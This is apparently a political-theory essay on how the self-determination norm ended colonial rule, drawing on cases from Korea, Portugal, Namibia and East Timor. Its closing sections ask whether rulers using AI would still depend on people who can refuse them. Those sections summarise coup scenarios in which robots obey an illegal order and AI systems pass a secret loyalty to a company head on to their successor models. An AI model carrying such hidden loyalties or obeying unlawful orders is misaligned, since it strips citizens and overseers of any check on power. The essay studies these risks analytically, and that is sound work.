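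The best evidence for Jackson's argument comes from places where the other explanations predict that colonial rule would continue. One is Nauru, a Pacific island that had about 6,000 inhabitants in the 1960s and was a United Nations trust territory administered by Australia. Its phosphate supplied farmers in Australia and New Zealand with cheap fertilizer. The islanders had no army, and Australia could easily have afforded to stay. Australia offered to resettle them off Queensland, but they refused and asked for independence, which they got in 1968 along with control of the phosphate. Australia had little reason to agree except that by then a refusal would have been very hard to defend, particularly at the United Nations.

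A single case like this cannot settle what happened elsewhere, so Crawford devotes a chapter of her book to alternative explanations and counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened if one cause had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. Part of her evidence concerns southern Africa between 1975 and 1990, when South Africa still ruled Namibia. She gives figures for South Africa's arms spending and for the size of the armed forces of South Africa, Angola, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. These figures bear on whether South Africa was too weak to stay in Namibia. She argues more generally that resources and circumstances limit what governments can do but usually leave them a choice.

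How much decolonization the norm caused depends on whether the norm includes colonized people's own belief in self-determination or only its acceptance among governments. Without the resolutions and speeches at the United Nations, Britain would almost certainly still have left India in 1947. It had lost control of much of the administration, Indian sailors had mutinied the year before, and the United Nations had barely begun to discuss colonies. But if Indians had never come to believe they were entitled to their own state, there might have been no mass movement for Britain to give way to. Wimmer and Feinstein mostly doubt the effect of a norm among governments. They give much less reason to doubt the importance of nationalism among the colonized.

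In much of Africa the norm probably changed the date of independence more than the outcome. Wimmer and Feinstein note that Britain had begun preparing for decolonization in the late 1930s. As late as January 1959, British ministers and governors thought that Tanganyika might become independent around 1970 and Kenya around 1975, but Tanganyika became independent in 1961 and Kenya in 1963. Tanganyika had seen no war, and its economic value had not collapsed in two years. The changes had mostly happened elsewhere: the deaths at Hola, the emergency in Nyasaland, de Gaulle's offer to Algeria and Belgium's sudden departure from the Congo. Each concession also made the next refusal harder to justify, as one would expect if a norm were speeding up decolonization. But fear of more violence also played a part, and the evidence is not good enough to say which did more to hasten Tanganyika's independence.

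The other explanations are weakest at explaining why colonies became independent instead of passing to another ruler. The costs of empire can explain why a ruler wanted to leave, but a ruler who wanted to leave could transfer a colony to another country. Spain sold the Caroline Islands to Germany in 1899, after losing a war. Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States in 1917, and two years later the victors of the First World War divided up Germany's colonies. Britain, France and Belgium could have looked for buyers in the 1950s, and they had a wealthy ally, but as far as the record shows, none of them seriously tried. When the victors of the Second World War could not agree on what to do with Italy's colonies, they referred the question to the United Nations, and Libya became independent.

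The self-determination norm was the main cause of independence in only a few places, most of them small and peaceful, but it probably hastened independence in many more. The case for the norm is strongest in explaining why decolonization was general, reaching valuable and worthless colonies, rebellious and quiet ones, under rulers who were growing richer as well as those in decline.

The norm also helps explain why decolonization lasted. Soon after the army mutiny in the Congo, the country's richest province seceded. Under the standard of civilization, other governments would have taken such disorder as proof that the country needed a foreign ruler. Belgian troops did return, and Belgium supported the secession, but no government proposed to make the Congo a colony again. Somalia had no effective national government for most of the 1990s, and nobody annexed it. Gartzke and Rohner would answer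 that conquest was no longer profitable. That may well be true of Somalia, but it is less convincing for the Congo, which had copper, or for Kuwait and Qatar, small states with oil that Britain released from its protection in 1961 and 1971.

Reus-Smit wrote that since the 1960s no state concerned with its moral standing could openly call itself an empire. President Trump's proposals for American sovereignty over Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal have since tested that claim. A norm can make conquest shameful but still possible, so whether such proposals succeed will depend partly on how much other governments are willing to do about them.

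## Rulers who did not accept the norm

Britain and France had parliaments, newspapers and some wish to look civilized, so their governments could come under pressure even from a norm their ministers did not believe in. Other colonial rulers censored the press, jailed their critics and treated United Nations resolutions as meddling. If these rulers gave up territory only after losing a war, people under a harsh ruler could expect to gain little by changing anyone's mind about colonial rule.

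### Orwell and Arendt on Gandhi

George Orwell, who had served in the imperial police in Burma, doubted that Gandhi's method would work everywhere. In his January 1949 essay "Reflections on Gandhi", he argued that British forbearance mattered less than Gandhi's being "always able to command publicity". Gandhi wanted to arouse the world, and the world can respond only to protests it hears about. Where opponents of the government disappear in the night, Orwell wrote, nobody can appeal to outside opinion, start a mass movement or even tell the government what the protesters want. He thought Russians could practice civil disobedience only if they all happened to have the same idea at once. This is an extreme form of the problem Kuran later modeled, in which people do not know how many others share their views.

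Orwell added in passing that even if all the Russians did resist together, the famine in Ukraine suggested it would make no difference. This is a separate obstacle, because a free press helps people organize but does not protect them from a government that knows they are starving and does not care. Orwell also saw more than British decency behind Gandhi's success. He thought officials treated Gandhi gently partly because he was useful to them in preventing violence, and he was certain that a Conservative government under Churchill would have acted differently from the Labour government that left India.

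Twenty years later the political theorist Hannah Arendt, a refugee from Nazi Germany, made the stronger claim that Gandhi's campaign, if waged against Stalin's Russia, Hitler's Germany or "even pre-war Japan", would have ended in "massacre and submission" (*Reflections on Violence*, 1969).

Arendt's claim rests on a distinction between power and violence. Power is what people have when they act together, and it lasts only as long as enough people support it. Violence relies on weapons and can, up to a point, work without many people. A gunman can make a crowd obey instantly, but he cannot make it support him. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, yet revolutions succeed because those weapons are useless once soldiers and police stop obeying orders. A government therefore needs power to use violence, and Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change that.

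Arendt's view that violence depends on power, and power on opinion, can be reconciled with what she wrote about Gandhi, because the opinion that matters here is that of the soldiers. A government can do without the support of the people it shoots at, provided it can find willing soldiers elsewhere, so Stalin need not have found a massacre as difficult as the British did. Arendt's example was Czechoslovakia after August 1968, where Soviet tanks met almost entirely nonviolent resistance. She wrote that foreign occupiers immediately look for local people to govern through, because ruling without them is very hard, though not impossible.

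She thought the British and French had good reasons for restraint, apart from any special kindness, because a country that rules by violence overseas may end up ruling that way at home. Césaire had also described this boomerang effect. France showed little restraint in Algeria, where the war killed hundreds of thousands of people, but her explanation of British restraint only requires that British politicians cared about Britain.

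Orwell and Arendt were both writing about nonviolent protest, so their arguments alone don't show that subject peoples can win only against rulers with a conscience. Colonies where people took up arms are also evidence on that broader claim.

### Korea after 1919

The March First movement of 1919 is a real case to compare with Arendt's remark about prewar Japan. It was a largely nonviolent mass campaign against Japanese rule in Korea, and it began a few weeks before Gandhi's first national campaign in India. Cumings (2021), in *Korea, A Unique Colony*, puts the number of demonstrators at half a million or more, with disturbances in over 600 places. The police could not cope, and Japan called in the army and navy. In one notorious case, gendarmes locked protesters in a church and burned it down. Japanese officials counted 553 dead and more than 12,000 arrests, while Korean nationalists counted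 7,500 dead and 45,000 arrests.

The Koreans organized all this without a free press, so Orwell overstated how much a mass movement needs one. Churches, colleges and a native Korean religion called Ch'ŏndogyo already connected people across the country. On March 10 the Japanese embassy in Washington and the State Department denied that Korea had an independence movement, but American and Canadian newspapers kept reporting on it, often on their front pages (The Korea Times, 2024). The coverage did not lead any government to act for the Koreans. According to *The March First Movement in America* (Palmer, 2020), the campaign improved American opinion of Koreans but failed to win recognition from the United States.

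The 1919 protests in Korea helped change how Japan governed the colony. Prime Minister Hara Kei replaced military rule with what he called a cultural policy, and promised to prepare Koreans for independence "in due course". The new governor-general, Saitō Makoto, explained the reforms to American readers in a January 1920 article, reprinted as Japan Society's *Home Rule in Korea?* He admitted that the Japanese were "principally responsible" for the situation. Korean officials would get the same pay as Japanese ones, Korean newspapers could appear, and flogging would end. Koreans might one day send representatives to the parliament in Tokyo, after they had shown themselves capable.

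Cumings thinks Japan's leaders suddenly saw that they were "colonizers in the wrong century". They had always wanted to be modern, and foreigners were now condemning their rule as out of date. The University of Pittsburgh's *Japanese Imperialism and Colonialism* gives more weight to the wish to prevent another March First and to Japan's more liberal politics after the First World War. These explanations are compatible. Japan adopted the doctrine of tutelage just as nationalists in several colonies were starting to reject it.

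The reforms were real, and they also made Japanese rule more secure. Koreans used their new freedom to found nationalist, socialist and communist groups, some openly and some in secret. But Japan intended the policy to win over moderates and isolate radicals, and it largely succeeded. In the 1930s, when Japan had left the League of Nations and was conquering parts of China, it put immense pressure on prominent Koreans to collaborate. By 1938, Ch'oe Rin, a key leader of the March First movement, was giving speeches praising the Japanese imperial household.

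Japanese rule in Korea ended in 1945 because Japan lost a world war. By Cumings' account, most Koreans had always considered it illegitimate, yet it lasted thirty-five years. This fits Arendt's prediction fairly well, although Korean resistance and foreign criticism did win about a decade of milder government. Self-determination played a part again only once Japan's defeat had become likely and the Allies had to decide what should happen to Korea. In 1943 they promised it independence "in due course", the same words Hara had used.

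### Portugal's provinces and its captains

António de Oliveira Salazar, Portugal's dictator until 1968, avoided defending colonialism at the United Nations by denying that he practiced it. A constitutional revision of 1951 turned the colonies into provinces of a single state spread over several continents. When the secretary-general asked in February 1956 whether Portugal had any dependent territories, his government answered that it had none. *The Referendum in the Portuguese Constitutional Experience* holds that this theory convinced nobody, but Reis (2013), in *Portugal and the UN*, shows that it worked quite well at first, because many governments did not want outsiders interpreting their own constitutions either. In 1957 the General Assembly split 35 to 35 on the question. Portugal lost the argument in December 1960, after sixteen new African members had joined.

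Hard-liners in Salazar's regime had objected to the renaming as a concession to foreign pressure, with some justification, since a government that felt free to ignore the norm would not have needed to change its constitution. But the change did very little for Angolans, and it made withdrawal harder. Marcello Caetano, who succeeded Salazar, told General António de Spínola that he would rather lose the war in Guinea than negotiate a way out of it. If Portugal was one indivisible country, negotiating over Guinea would have called its claim to Angola into question as well.

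Portugal's allies put some pressure on it, but not for long. In March 1961 the Kennedy administration voted against Portugal in the Security Council, and it supported both Angolan rebels and a failed military plot against Salazar. Within about a year it had eased the pressure, mainly because it wanted to keep its air base in the Azores. Portugal relied less on American aid and loans than other small colonial powers had, and it could get weapons from France and West Germany. Until the early 1970s at least one Western government with a veto was always willing to block serious measures. UN votes against Portugal also helped Salazar at home, where he told the Portuguese that they were fighting "proudly alone".

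By 1964 Portugal was at war in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique and needed soldiers. Four generals later cited a count of only 181 desertions in the colonies as a sign that the public supported the war. Cardina and Martins's *Evading the War* counts 8,639 in the colonies and Portugal together between 1961 and 1973, based on military and police files that have gaps. The yearly count rose from under 100 in the first three years to 1,405 in 1973. In Angola and Mozambique most of the deserters were locally recruited troops. Far more young men never reported at all. Cardina estimates that around 200,000 missed their army medical inspection, nearly 20 percent of those called in Portugal itself.

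These figures are weak evidence of opposition to colonial rule. Hundreds of thousands of Portuguese were leaving for better-paid work in France in those years, and many of the missing recruits would probably have left anyway. Desertion also did not stop the war, since the army could still fill its ranks.

Junior officers in the Armed Forces Movement brought Portugal's colonial wars to an end by overthrowing Caetano in a coup on April 25, 1974. Varela (2012), in *one, two, three MFA*, reports that 703 of the army's 4,165 permanent officers took part, and that four-fifths of those were captains and majors. They were not very political and mainly wanted to stop fighting a war they thought Portugal had lost. According to Skórzyński (2025), their protest began over how the army treated them and only later became a plan to end the wars. Some surely believed that Africans had a right to independence,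 but many could have joined the coup without believing it.

Portuguese colonial rule ended because soldiers would no longer fight for it, and self-determination affected them mostly indirectly. Reis argues that the approval of most UN members, and the foreign help it brought, kept the guerrillas going long enough to exhaust the army. He thinks attention at the UN even helped set off the Angolan revolt of 1961. Two months before it began, the rebel leader Holden Roberto was telling his followers that international soldiers would help them. This was a wild exaggeration, but it was believable because UN troops were in neighboring Congo.

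The norm mattered more directly after the coup. Spínola, now president, hoped for a slow transfer of power that would keep at least Angola associated with Portugal. The captains, the Socialists and the Communists wanted independence. Guinea-Bissau had declared independence in 1973, and most states already recognized it. Duarte's *Os Militares Portugueses na Guiné-Bissau* describes how officers there arranged the withdrawal locally with the guerrillas without waiting for Lisbon. In July Spínola signed a law that recognized the right of peoples to self-determination "in accordance with the Charter of the United Nations", as translated by the news site Ver Angola. Portugal's African colonies were all independent within nineteen months of the coup.

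### Namibia and the homelands

South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, since the First World War as a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa was there illegally. South Africa stayed for almost two more decades, fighting the Namibian independence movement, SWAPO, and sending troops deep into Angola.

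South Africa agreed in December 1988 to leave Namibia. The historian Christopher Saunders writes that scholars generally regard its military reverses in Angola earlier that year as the most important reason, though economic pressure also contributed. The Cuban and Angolan forces there had modern Soviet aircraft, while South Africa could not replace the planes it lost because of an arms embargo, according to Phambili (1988), a periodical that plainly sided with the Angolans. The Security Council had imposed the embargo in 1977, mostly because of how South Africa treated its own black population, so if Phambili was right about the planes, foreign disapproval of that treatment contributed to the military reverses.

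Other accounts give diplomacy more weight. A briefing by the British think tank ODI cites both rising military costs and international pressure. Melber, in *Namibia*, calls direct UN involvement an important factor and describes the transition as "controlled change, which finally resulted in changed control". Saunders notes that the United States spent much more time on Namibia than on majority rule in Zimbabwe or in South Africa itself. The UN's main contribution was probably to settle the terms of a withdrawal in advance. South Africa had accepted a UN plan for elections in 1978 and then stalled for ten years. When the war became too expensive, it had an agreed way out, which led to a sovereign Namibia rather than a South African client state.

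The South African government tried to use self-determination to preserve white rule inside its own borders. It divided the black population into ten supposed nations and assigned each a "homeland". The homelands together made up about 13 percent of the country. They were to become independent, and their people, including the millions who lived and worked elsewhere, would then lose their South African citizenship. Four homelands accepted independence on these terms, starting with Transkei in 1976.

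The South African government defended independence for the homelands in the language of the United Nations. In the May 1977 debate on independence for the Tswana homeland, P. T. C. du Plessis praised the bill for giving "the right to self-determination to all the peoples living in South Africa" (Hansard, *House of Assembly*, 1977). An opponent called the policy a way of "tricking the Tswana people out of their legitimate share of the wealth". In October 1976, 134 states had voted in the General Assembly to reject Transkei's independence and to ask all governments not to recognize it. Only South Africa recognized it. A government speaker later recalled joking to Transkei's prime minister that his only hope of recognition was to declare war on South Africa (Hansard, *House of Assembly*, 1978).

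The imitation failed because outsiders looked at who had drawn the borders and who had been left out of the decision. Yet South Africa's leaders took another fourteen years to start giving up white rule. They depended on black workers, who formed strong unions and struck repeatedly in the 1980s. They also depended on foreign credit, and in 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans and other banks followed. A year later the American Congress passed sanctions over President Reagan's veto, though economists still disagree about how much they hurt. The decline of the Soviet Union also made white leaders less afraid of the African National Congress. In a 1992 referendum more than two-thirds of white voters supported negotiations. Many had presumably concluded that the alternative was worse, whatever they thought of racial equality. The homelands disappeared with the first general election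 open to all races, in April 1994.

### Indonesia in East Timor

East Timor was the only Portuguese colony that another country seized after the captains' coup. Indonesia invaded in December 1975, nine days after the main local party declared independence. Like South Africa, Indonesia staged an act of self-determination. In May 1976 an assembly of selected delegates in Dili asked to join Indonesia, much as representatives in western New Guinea had done in 1969, and two months later President Suharto declared East Timor a province. East Timor's truth commission later concluded that at least 100,000 people, out of a population of about 650,000, were killed or died of hunger and illness under the occupation.

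For years the norm did almost nothing for the East Timorese. The United Nations never accepted the annexation, but General Assembly resolutions on East Timor lost support until the last one, in 1982, passed by only 50 votes to 46. The United States supplied most of Indonesia's weapons and valued Suharto as an anticommunist. Australia formally recognized the annexation and in 1989 signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil under the sea between them. Portugal kept raising the issue, using skills that Reis thinks its diplomats had learned while defending their own empire at the UN.

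In November 1991, Indonesian soldiers fired on mourners at the Santa Cruz cemetery in Dili, East Timor, and a British cameraman, Max Stahl, filmed it. He buried the tapes in a grave and later got them out of the country. The publicity led people in many countries to form campaign groups, and the American Congress to cut off a military training program for Indonesia. Indonesia still kept control of East Timor, because Suharto could do without the training and the territory had too few people for a strike or boycott there to trouble his government.

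The Asian financial crisis of 1997 ruined Indonesia's economy and made it dependent on the International Monetary Fund. Suharto resigned in May 1998 after riots and student protests that had little to do with East Timor. His successor, B. J. Habibie, wanted to be rid of East Timor because it cost money and embarrassed Indonesia abroad, and in January 1999 he offered its people a choice between autonomy within Indonesia and independence. That August, 78.5 percent of voters rejected autonomy. In response, militias organized by the army killed more than a thousand people and burned most of Dili.

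In the following days President Clinton suspended military ties, and American officials and international lenders warned that Indonesia's loans were at risk. On September 12 Habibie agreed to let in an Australian-led force. Clinton's threat would probably have worked in 1975, when Indonesia also relied on American weapons, but President Ford was unwilling to make it. Indonesia's allies and lenders enforced the norm of self-determination only after Indonesia had come to need them badly and they had begun to care about East Timor.

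### Where nobody the ruler needs objects

China still rules Tibet, which its army entered in 1950. In 1961, when the People's Republic did not hold China's seat at the United Nations, the General Assembly called for respect for the Tibetans' right to self-determination. No government recognizes Tibet as independent, and in 2008 Britain dropped an old position that had stopped short of accepting full Chinese sovereignty. The Dalai Lama, who fled in 1959, has for decades asked only for autonomy. In July 2025 he announced that his foundation would choose his successor, and China insisted that the choice needed its approval.

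Many people abroad sympathize with the Tibetans, but China depends on few of them, and most governments need Chinese trade more than China needs their approval. Tibetans make up about 0.5 percent of China's population, so the government can staff the army and the upper administration in Tibet with people from elsewhere in China, most of whom regard Tibet as part of their own country. The norm has failed there so far, except that it has led Beijing to describe its rule as autonomy.

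Morocco has done better in Western Sahara because its allies have come to support its position. In 1991 it accepted a ceasefire and a UN referendum on independence, but the referendum never took place because the two sides could not agree on who should vote. The United States recognized Moroccan sovereignty in December 2020, and Spain, France and Britain later endorsed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan rule. In October 2025 the Security Council adopted that plan as the basis for negotiations, with eleven votes in favor and none against. The one serious obstacle was an October 2024 ruling by the European Union's highest court, which struck down trade agreements that covered the territory without its people's consent. The EU and Morocco replaced the agreements a year later.

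Both governments have also encouraged or allowed large numbers of their own people to move in. Where newcomers are the majority, a free vote may no longer threaten the ruler's control. In a 1972 letter about New Caledonia, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, advised that in the long run only a majority from outside the Pacific would prevent the indigenous Kanaks from making nationalist demands.

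In the United States, Canada, Australia and much of South America, disease, war and dispossession had reduced the original population to a minority long before anyone spoke of self-determination. The settlers wanted its land more than its labor. As a majority, they could claim self-determination for themselves, and the norm protected the states they had built. In Algeria, Kenya and Rhodesia, settlers were outnumbered and relied on African workers. All three came under majority rule between 1962 and 1980, despite the settlers' determined resistance.

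Reis notes that when Belgium suggested in the early 1950s that the UN should look into native peoples everywhere, the United States, Australia and many Latin American governments were among those opposed. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States were also the only states to vote against the 2007 declaration on indigenous rights, though all four later endorsed it. Indigenous peoples have made some gains through the courts and the conscience of their fellow citizens. In 1992 Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody when the British came. The ruling allowed some communities to claim title to land, but the majority has kept political control of the country.

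### Who has to care

These cases suggest that a subject people can win independence even from a ruler who feels no moral duty to grant it. Salazar, Caetano and Suharto never accepted that their subjects had a right to leave, and there is little sign that the South African government of 1988 thought it owed Namibia its freedom. The territories in these cases all became independent. In Portugal and Indonesia, the men who had refused to give way lost office without changing their minds, and their successors had less reason to hold on.

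But each time, people the ruler could not easily replace had to apply pressure or refuse to cooperate. For Portugal these were its officers, and for Indonesia its lenders and its arms supplier. Arendt's distinction explains this better than her remark about Gandhi because it focuses on the people who make a ruler's violence possible. Her remark treats Britain, Russia, Germany and Japan as having fixed characters, yet the Indonesian army that ignored international objections in 1975 had to let foreign troops land in 1999.

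People a ruler depends on can also refuse to cooperate for reasons that have nothing to do with legitimacy. Portugal's captains were tired of fighting a losing war, and the banks that left South Africa were at least partly worried about their money. A colony can become free that way, or because another army defeats its ruler, as in Korea. A loss of legitimacy can end a ruler's domination only if someone he depends on cares whether his rule is rightful, and cares enough to give something up. The ruler himself need not care. This condition has not been met in Tibet, whose sympathizers lack leverage over the Chinese government. In East Timor it went unmet for two decades because governments with leverage over Indonesia did not use it.

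This conclusion rests on a few cases, and it is easier to see whom a ruler depended on after he has fallen. Rulers seem to have understood their dependence, since many of them tried to rely less on people who might object. Portugal found new arms suppliers when the Americans became difficult, and South Africa built its own weapons industry. Morocco won over the governments that could have pressed it to hold a referendum, and Messmer wanted enough immigrants to outvote the Kanaks.

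## Would those who rule through AI depend on people who can refuse?

Portugal and Indonesia gave up territories after people they relied on withdrew their support. In the debate on AI risk, some people doubt that a ruler with advanced AI would have to fear anything similar. In full, the argument is:

1. Delegitimation helped end colonial rule.
2. Delegitimation can end a ruler's domination only if the ruler cares whether the rule is rightful, or depends on people who care.
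3. People who rule by means of AI, or AI systems that themselves rule, might neither care nor depend on anyone who does.
4. So delegitimation might be unable to end their rule.

The history supports a modest form of the first premise, since the loss of legitimacy hastened independence in many colonies but rarely caused it alone. The second premise rests on fewer cases. It also applies to courts and parliaments, because a judge can restrain a ruler only if officials and police carry out the judgment. If the police were machines that obeyed only the ruler, the judge could not restrain him.

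Even if the argument is sound, disempowerment need not be permanent. A stronger rival could defeat a ruler who relied on AI, much as Japan's defeat freed Korea. The ruler might also fall out with his partners, or decide that ruling was not worth the trouble. But a ruler who depended on nobody would be safe from people's war-weariness as well as their moral disapproval, since machines would not tire of a losing war as Portugal's captains did. Dependence on people therefore matters a great deal, whether or not AI systems turn out to have moral concerns.

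### Robot soldiers and loyal officials

Arendt wrote in 1969 that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who could control them only by standing together. A totalitarian ruler needed secret police and informers. She allowed one possible exception, robot soldiers, which might let one man with a "pushbutton" destroy anyone he pleased. She also cited a forecast, which proved much too early, that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years.

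Robot soldiers would not replace the informers, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases helped to quell it.

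In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a ruler might come to command such machines. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robots in a hurry, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, and the robots later carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. In another, the head of an AI company has AI systems build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, and armies end up using machines that answer to him.

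Once in power, such a ruler could replace officials and striking workers with AI, and eventually even the people who had helped him. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that would-be autocrats today need plausible ideologies and justifications to keep their supporters. A ruler would not have to offer any to AI systems that simply followed instructions. This threatens legitimacy as a restraint more directly than better weapons do, because he would no longer have to justify himself even to the people who staff his regime.

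Davidson thinks a loyal tenth of the armed forces might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and public buildings to make their victory look settled. Soldiers who oppose the coup stay quiet because they cannot tell how many others oppose it too, which is the problem Kuran described.

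But taking power is easier than keeping it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and would not cooperate. A small automated force might have captured the capital for those officers, but it could not have run the ports or the civil service. A ruler would need to automate much of a society's work, as well as its army, to hold out against the whole society.

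*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Laws work partly by threatening punishment, and AI agents lack the fears and feelings that make such threats effective, so "machine loyalty" would not be real loyalty. The regime would also face a growing number of citizens without work. A dictator therefore has good reason to worry about AI, but this is less comforting for his subjects, because machines that stopped obeying him might not obey anyone else either. Arendt observed that when a government's power collapses, a group of people still has to be ready to take it up.

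### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose influence without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes their account before criticizing it. In that account, AI systems become better than human experts, replace workers and take over economic decisions. They eventually run a bureaucracy that is effective but leaves citizens no real part in government.

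Rulers could stop depending on their citizens without anyone planning it. Governments have had to take account of citizens partly because citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, its government could tax the companies that owned them and would lose less by neglecting everyone else. Some oil-producing states are a partial precedent, since they need little tax from their people and can use oil money to keep important groups loyal. Competition would speed up this change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that a military that kept slower human operators while its rivals replaced theirs could look irresponsible.

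Carvalho describes a similar outcome, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent strikes and riots, which threatened their safety and disrupted production. AI and robots could remove this motive. His example is a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays taxes and hires cooks and gardeners. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food and run its house, leaving no sales to tax and no workers to bargain with. Carvalho doubts that moral commitment would then protect democracy, because the rich would hardly meet anyone else, whereas even a feudal lord had to deal with his steward and blacksmith.

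Carvalho calls the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent, thinking mainly of what happened to their skills and communities. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed customs, and people lost the ability to sustain ways of life that were thousands of years old. He fears that people who cannot compete with AI will similarly stop learning skills and passing them on.

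Settlers in North America and Australia had little need for Indigenous people's labor, so Indigenous people had little to withhold. If rulers no longer needed human labor, most people could also have little to withhold. Many of them now have votes, property and legal rights, so they would start from a stronger position, but those advantages would help only if people used them before their labor lost its value.

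Jedlička thinks people would use their power to refuse. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. People also respond to what they expect. Customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their livelihoods to AI may organize long before that happens.

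He is surely right that there would be opposition, but Koreans also resisted Japan and did not end its rule. Opponents of rule through AI would have to win while governments still needed them, and if the change were gradual, they might find it hard to tell when that time was running out.

### How much work would a ruler have to automate?

One objection is that AI systems short of superintelligence would still need people to mine metals, run power plants and repair machines. This would stop being true with what Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, calls self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines this as AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain themselves and grow without any human mental or physical labor, even if a plague killed everyone.

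Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers such AI plausible within five to ten years. According to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it could take fifty years or longer, because robots and self-driving cars have progressed more slowly than people expected. A summary of another interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, reports that she expects AI systems to use human workers to build robots at first, and perhaps to manage without those workers within a year or two. If she is right, human labor would give people leverage only briefly, whereas most African colonies became independent some forty years after the petitions of 1919.

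A ruler could become secure well before AI was self-sufficient. The administration of the Dutch East Indies in 1928, where about 250,000 local people held nine-tenths of the government posts, gives a rough idea of how much automation this might take. Suppose that every post contributes equally, that the Dutch staff never refuse to work and that machines don't either. If machines do a share *a* of the local staff's work, and a share *r* of the remaining local staff walk out, the share of the government's work that still gets done is

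1 − 0.9(1 − a)r

Suppose also that the government collapses if less than a share *m* of its work gets done. To bring it down, the share of the remaining local staff who walk out must be greater than

(1 − m) / 0.9(1 − a)

The table gives this share for a government that can survive on half its normal work and for one that needs four-fifths.

| Local staff's work done by machines | Walkout needed if half the work is enough | Walkout needed if four-fifths is necessary |
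|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 22% |
| 25% | 74% | 30% |
| 50% | impossible | 44% |
| 75% | impossible | 89% |
| 90% | impossible | impossible |

The government that can keep running with only half its work done can withstand a walkout by all its local staff once machines do about 44 percent of what those staff did. The more fragile government can withstand one once machines do about 78 percent.

Partial automation also makes a walkout harder to organize. The more fragile government collapses if about 56,000 people walk out, whether it still employs 250,000 local staff or only 125,000. But 56,000 is nearly half of the smaller staff, and the government would presumably have dismissed the people it trusted least.

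Machines might be much cheaper than the extra Dutchmen the colonial government could not afford. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 if manufacturers made many more. Robots would also have to become much more capable to match people at every task.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that all jobs matter equally. If only a few hundred people know how to repair the power stations or chip factories, they could stop a government that had automated 95 percent of its work. Which jobs are left to people therefore matters more than the share of work that machines do. A sensible ruler would automate the critical jobs early, or pay and guard the people who do them, but some of those jobs may also be the hardest to automate.

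A ruler can also need people's work without needing their consent, as forced rubber collection in the Congo showed. Skilled work is harder to force, because a clerk or an engineer can do a job badly without anyone noticing. AI systems that checked every document and repair might detect this. Even a ruler who still needed human engineers would then have less reason to worry about what they thought of him.

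### Rivals and recognition

A ruler with AI might still need allies against other rulers who had it. Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI among many independent institutions so they can keep one another in check. Carvalho expects that ordinary citizens may have to rely on rivalry between factions of the elite. He thinks this danger would shrink if advanced AI became cheap enough for every country to run its own. He found this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an inexpensive model in January 2025.

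Rivalry between powers did not reliably help colonized peoples. Before 1914 the European empires competed mostly over who would rule Africans and Asians. Cold War rivalry helped colonized peoples more, because the Soviet Union armed guerrillas in the Portuguese colonies and both superpowers wanted votes at the United Nations. These outsiders had something to gain from the colonized, but a ruler whose machines did the fighting would have less reason to arm a rival's subjects. In an even contest, a little human help might still be worth having.

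Rulers may also want recognition. *International Crises of Legitimacy* (Reus-Smit, 2007) quotes the political scientist Inis Claude's remark that "emperors may be nude, but they do not like to be so". If several people ruled through AI, each might want the others to treat him as a proper head of government rather than a gangster. That would give them a reason to respect whatever standards they shared.

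The standards would not necessarily include the consent of the governed, which the empires of 1914 did not require of one another. Former colonies later made the standards stricter by joining the states that applied them, but people living under AI rule could not do this until some of them had regained power. Still, today's governments accept self-determination at least in words, so a ruler who wanted their recognition in the next few years would have to pretend to have his people's consent. South Africa and Indonesia had to do the same, and their opponents could expose the pretense.

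### Could AI persuade people to consent?

A ruler who still needed people might use AI to win them over. Reus-Smit argues that ruling without a recognized right is possible but takes a lot of resources, because the ruler has to rely on threats, bribes and favors. Threats stop working when the balance of force shifts, and bribed supporters expect to be paid again. A legitimate ruler also gets voluntary obedience, sometimes from people acting against their own interests.

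Reus-Smit adds that "auto-legitimation is an oxymoron". A ruler's claim that his rule is rightful makes it legitimate only if other people accept the claim. An endorsement from AI systems built to agree with the ruler would therefore add no legitimacy, because it would only repeat his own claim. But Reus-Smit's definition leaves open how people come to accept a ruler. If a government's chatbots persuaded most of the population, its rule would be legitimate in the descriptive sense, however unjust it was. Whether chatbots could do this is an empirical question.

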